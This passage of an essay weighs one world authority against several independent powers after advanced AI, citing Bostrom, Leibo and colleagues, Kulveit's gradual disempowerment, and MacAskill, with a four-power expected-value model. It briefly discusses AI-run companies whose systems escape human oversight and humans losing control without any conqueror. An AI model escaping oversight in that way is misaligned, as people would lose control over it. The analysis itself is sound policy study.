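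They also think nobody is likely to reverse the transition, because whoever is steering can stop rival forces from growing. This is partly true by definition, since a ruler who can still lose control to an unforeseen change hasn't completed the transition. But it is uncertain whether anyone could ever see far enough ahead to complete it. Rulers have often mistakenly believed they understood their societies well enough to control them.

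Many people with different aims could make the transition together, so it doesn't require a singleton. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think a liberal democracy with well-informed voters could do it. But they expect it to be harder for a group with scattered power, whose members have to agree with each other and predict the effects of their own rivalry. A singleton, however, might never make the transition, because it might not care about the distant future. Their argument gives more reason to worry about who ends up in charge, and how wisely they act, than to want only one power.

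### What independent powers can do

If a country with independent neighbours adopts a ruinous policy, its people can see that others are doing better, and reformers can copy them. Bostrom adds that other states can intervene and that better technology can filter in from abroad. He accepts that if a singleton went wrong, a whole civilisation would go wrong with it. Independent powers can also try different ways of life without anyone's permission. Because no one holds all the force, a group that loses an argument in one place may be able to continue it elsewhere.

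Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, give a more philosophical reason to prefer many centres of power. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. In their view, many disagreements come from incompatible values or ways of life, and no amount of education or debate would resolve them.

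Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large patchwork quilt. Communities keep their own norms, while courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise stitch them together. Opposing parties in a parliament can pass laws without sharing values, as long as they follow its rules. Leibo and colleagues would spread decisions about AI over many overlapping centres of authority. They think the greatest danger is that one party or tightly knit coalition gains overwhelming power.

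If they are right, a world authority that waits for humanity to agree on its future may wait forever. It would then have to stay in power indefinitely or declare some of the parties mistaken. Leibo and colleagues warn that trying to put a single vision into practice can become coercive in this way.

But they go further than the case for many powers requires, because they don't assume that communities will come to agree even on questions of fact. Whether a particular AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on a community's standards of evidence. Neighbours can't tolerate different decisions about launching such a machine the way they tolerate different religions, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

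One of their examples, the American federal government's enforcement of desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, also counts against their argument. There, a higher authority overruled local communities to protect people living in them. Great powers have no such authority above them. The quilt is therefore better evidence that people can live differently within one legal order than that several armed powers can live safely without one.

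Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hopes to make independence safer through technology. His programme, "d/acc", would speed up work on defences that don't give anyone power over others, such as cleaner indoor air to limit pandemics and software that is harder to hack. In Assadi's terms, he is trying to create a strong defensive advantage.

Better air filters and safer software would be useful under almost any world order, so this programme is easy to support. It could also reduce how much policing a guardian had to do. But nobody knows whether technology will favour defence in the long run, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident either way. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, some weapons may have no defence that works in time.

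### Losing control without a conqueror

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of a world with many powers even if no AI seized it. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI takes over these roles, these institutions have less reason to look after people. Anyone who keeps slower and more expensive humans in charge may be outcompeted by those who don't.

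Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe a similar process in business. A company today can pursue its owners' and employees' values as well as profit, partly because its competitors employ people with consciences and can't easily expand to replace it. Companies run by AI might lack both limits. Competition could then become so severe that companies could survive only by pursuing efficiency and growth. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D suspect that the owners would eventually use their AI to agree on something better, but this might fail if too many of the systems escaped human oversight.

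Four countries with different constitutions could all hand the same decisions to the same kinds of machine because each feared the others. This is a serious objection to the hope that many powers will preserve many ways of life.

The full process requires AI that can do nearly all human work, so a ban on AGI would hold it back. A weaker form could still develop under the ban, because broad systems below AGI can already do some of the office work that gives employees a little power over their employers.

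A single authority could stop this race, because it would have no rival forcing it to automate. But if it replaced its officials and soldiers with obedient machines, it too would have little reason to listen to its citizens. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrain competition, but it supports a single authority only if people keep control of that authority.

### A model with four powers

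Suppose one authority controls all the world's resources and has a 30% chance of having good aims. The future is worth 1 if its aims are good and 0 otherwise. Now suppose instead that four powers each control a quarter of the resources, and that each independently has a 30% chance of having good aims. Each power with good aims adds 0.25 to the value of the future.

The expected value is 0.3 in both cases, since 4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.3. But the chance that at least some of the world's resources serve good aims is 30% with one authority and

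1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

with four powers. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid a total loss should therefore prefer four. There is a price, though, because the chance that all four have good aims is only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Someone whose main concern is that no part of the world should be under terrible rule would do better with one authority, which offers a 30% chance of that.

The 76% figure assumes that the four powers' aims are independent. If all four relied on the same AI model for advice, or a single ideology spread worldwide, they might all make the same mistake. If there is an even chance that the four powers share one set of aims, good or bad, and their aims are otherwise independent, the chance that some good survives falls to 53%.

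Other changes to the model affect the expected value as well. In each row below, the chance of good aims stays at 30%.

| Assumption | One authority | Four powers |
|---|---|---|
| Value rises in proportion to resources | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The same, with a 20% chance of a war that destroys everything | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Good powers trade with bad ones | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Bad powers extort half of what good ones have | 0.30 | 0.15 |
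| Each extra share of resources adds less value | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Each extra share of resources adds more value | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| One bad power ruins everything | 0.30 | 0.01 |

### War

A war that destroyed everything would count against independence. A war with a winner might also remove the main advantage of independence, because the world would end up under one authority anyway. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sees no reason to expect people with the correct moral views to be more likely to win a contest of force. They could be less likely to win if they refused to use the cruellest methods. If each bad power in the model were twice as likely to win as each good one, the chance of a good winner would fall from 30% to about 20%.

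Rational powers should prefer a bargain to a war, since war destroys things that both sides want, but Assadi explains why they may fail to reach one. Suppose two states agree that the stronger would win a war 60% of the time. The weaker could give up 60% of the disputed resources to avoid fighting, but this would strengthen its rival, which might then demand more. The two states could jointly build machines to enforce the bargain, if each could trust that the other hadn't tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest with a nuclear disarmament theme, entrants had to write innocent-looking code that would cheat an inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

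The quality of the future might still matter more than the risk of war. MacAskill thinks, roughly, that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving humanity will achieve less than 10% of what it could. If independence raised the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible, the gain would offset a 20% risk of total destruction, because an 80% chance of 12.5% is worth as much as a certainty of 10%. Most people alive would reject this trade because they would bear the risk. It also assumes that independence improves the future by that much, which is far harder to show than the danger of war.

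### Trade and threats

Powers with different values can often do better by trading than by ignoring each other. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a majority with ordinary ideas of a good life and a minority who want to maximise total well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it cared about.

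The trade row of the table assumes that if at least one power has good aims, it can persuade each of the others to do half as much good as it would have done in their place, while giving up almost nothing. The figure is the same if each badly run power instead has an even chance of copying a better neighbour. A single authority with bad aims has no other power to trade with or learn from.

Trade is less useful when several powers want unlimited resources for incompatible purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but disagree about which deity. Neither can offer anything the other wants more than the disputed resources. Either would do better trading with an environmentalist.

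Threats are worse than a failure to trade. If one power cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few threats that were carried out could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. In the extortion row, good powers are assumed to lose half of what they have whenever a bad one exists, and this alone makes four powers half as good as one. A court with power over all four might prevent extortion, but then the four would no longer be fully independent.

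### When extra resources matter less, or more

The table's figure of 0.47 comes from taking the square root of the share of resources under good control, so a quarter of the resources achieves half of the possible value. This suits moral views on which a limited number of flourishing societies would be nearly as good as an enormous number. On such views, four powers do better than one even if they face a 30% chance of total destruction, and one authority does better only if that chance exceeds about 36%.

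Squaring the share instead gives 0.14. A quarter of the resources then achieves only a sixteenth of the possible value, which might be true of a great project that needs nearly everyone's help. Preventing a dangerous AI is an extreme case, because good behaviour from three powers achieves nothing if a fourth destroys the world by building it. The last row therefore fits the danger a guardian is supposed to deal with, while the rows that favour independence fit questions about how people should live.

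### How many people have a say

Counting independent powers can mislead, because each might be a democracy or a dictatorship. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason to care about how widely people share power within each one. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can use for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values the first use a thousand times as much as the second.

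Acting alone, everyone chooses the private good. But if they all switch together, each gives up one unit of the private good and gets a million times as much of the shared one, which makes them all a thousand times better off by their own standards.

If only four owners switch together from a private good to a shared one, each gets four times as much of the shared good as they would by switching alone. They would do so only if they valued the shared good more than a quarter as much as the private one. In this respect, four dictators are much closer to one dictator than to a democracy. A world republic with billions of voters would share power far more widely than four dictators who divided the planet between them.

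Sharing power widely isn't enough by itself, because each owner would rather keep a private galaxy and let others pay for shared goods. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve through voluntary contracts, even with very advanced technology. It prefers widely shared power under a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they have voted for, and warns against a world of millions of independent political units with no way to make anyone contribute.

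The argument depends heavily on what people want. Some people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on others, and cooperation wouldn't make them spend more. A goal that everyone shares could also be worthless or cruel. Even so, the example shows why "one or many" is the wrong way to describe the choice, since a single authority accountable to billions of people may have more of the advantages of pluralism than several unaccountable powers.

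### A narrow authority with diversity beneath it

The model's results suggest a compromise in which one authority deals with the few dangers that any single power could inflict on everyone, and leaves everything else to independent communities. Bostrom allows for a singleton of this kind when he writes that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Reformers in a badly run region could then still point to better ones. MacAskill's viatopia is similar in that it combines very low existential risk with room for many moral views to flourish.

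An authority that only has to prevent catastrophe needs less virtue than a full world government, because it doesn't have to know what a good society is. Nearly every ruler wants to stay alive, so the chance that its aims suit this one job should be well above the model's 30%. That doesn't show that it would be competent, or that it wouldn't abuse the force it needs.

Supporters of this compromise don't always mention that an authority limited to preventing worldwide catastrophes has to tolerate terrible governments beneath it. In the four-power model, the chance that at least one region has bad aims is over 99%. The authority might even protect such governments by stopping their neighbours from invading. If it also enforces basic rights and free emigration, more people can escape abuse. But someone then has to decide which local practices count as abuse, and communities will disagree about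 that for the reasons Leibo and colleagues give.

### A coalition of democracies

Another middle option is for a group of democracies to gain the lead in AI together. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says he wants to prevent even a democratic country from dominating the world, because democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human workers and soldiers. Among plans with a single leader, he thinks the most promising are those led by a country that spreads power widely within itself, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a fully global project.

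A coalition has some checks that don't depend on promises. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control important parts of the supply chain for AI chips. MacAskill suggests that American allies could strengthen their position by building more data centres and factories for the most advanced chips. A member that tried to take over the coalition would then risk losing supplies it couldn't quickly replace. This protection would weaken as the leading member built up its own stock of chips.

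To countries outside it, the coalition could look much like a conqueror. China and Russia would have no vote in it, and a promise from several democracies to respect their independence might reassure them no more than a promise from one. If they expected the coalition to dominate them, they would have the same reasons to race or sabotage it as they would a single rival.

MacAskill proposes offering the outsiders a share. He argues that "having only 80% of a very large pie" is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options have the same expected size, so the argument works only for someone who gains less and less from each extra slice. Most voters and governments probably do, but a leader with limitless ambitions, who would be the most dangerous person to have in charge, might not.

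He admits that a project including China looks extremely infeasible in the present political climate, but notes that this can change. Egypt and Israel, for example, became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars. A smaller coalition could therefore start without its main rivals and admit them later, though its rules would have to leave room for them from the beginning.

### Would a narrow authority stay narrow?

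MacAskill expects that if AI improves very rapidly, whichever country or multilateral project controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, without anyone planning it. A guardian with a system short of AGI would have less power to offer, so this tendency would be weaker. But the guardian would still have the best surveillance and the final say over the use of force, and people would bring it problems that nobody else could solve.

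The job of a world authority meant only to prevent catastrophes could grow quickly once countries expand into space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and MacAskill warns that a country able to collect much of it could outgrow all the others without using force. Peaceful growth isn't a catastrophe, so a strictly narrow authority would have to allow it, and might then be unable to restrain that country. To go on preventing catastrophes, the authority would have to regulate who may use the resources of the solar system, and it would be hard to call an authority with such enormous economic power minimal.

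Bostrom says it would be a mistake to assume that a singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their powers. This is a fair point about a machine whose goals really are narrow. But people would have to run an authority that relied on AI short of AGI, so the worry about those habits mostly remains.

Limited authorities have not always stayed limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency has, but it has no force of its own and relies mainly on offering or withholding help with civilian nuclear power. A guardian that weak would fail, since a state could defy it. The American states began with a loose confederation in 1781, whose Congress couldn't levy taxes, and replaced it with a much stronger government in 1789. They did so because the confederation couldn't do its job, and a narrow authority would face the same problem whenever a new danger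 appeared.

Expiry dates could help end a guardian's rule, and they could also make growth harder. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. MacAskill cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

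Intelsat's members could refuse to sign because each still had its own government. The members of a narrow world authority could refuse to give it new powers only if they kept some independent strength, which would also leave some of the old danger of war.
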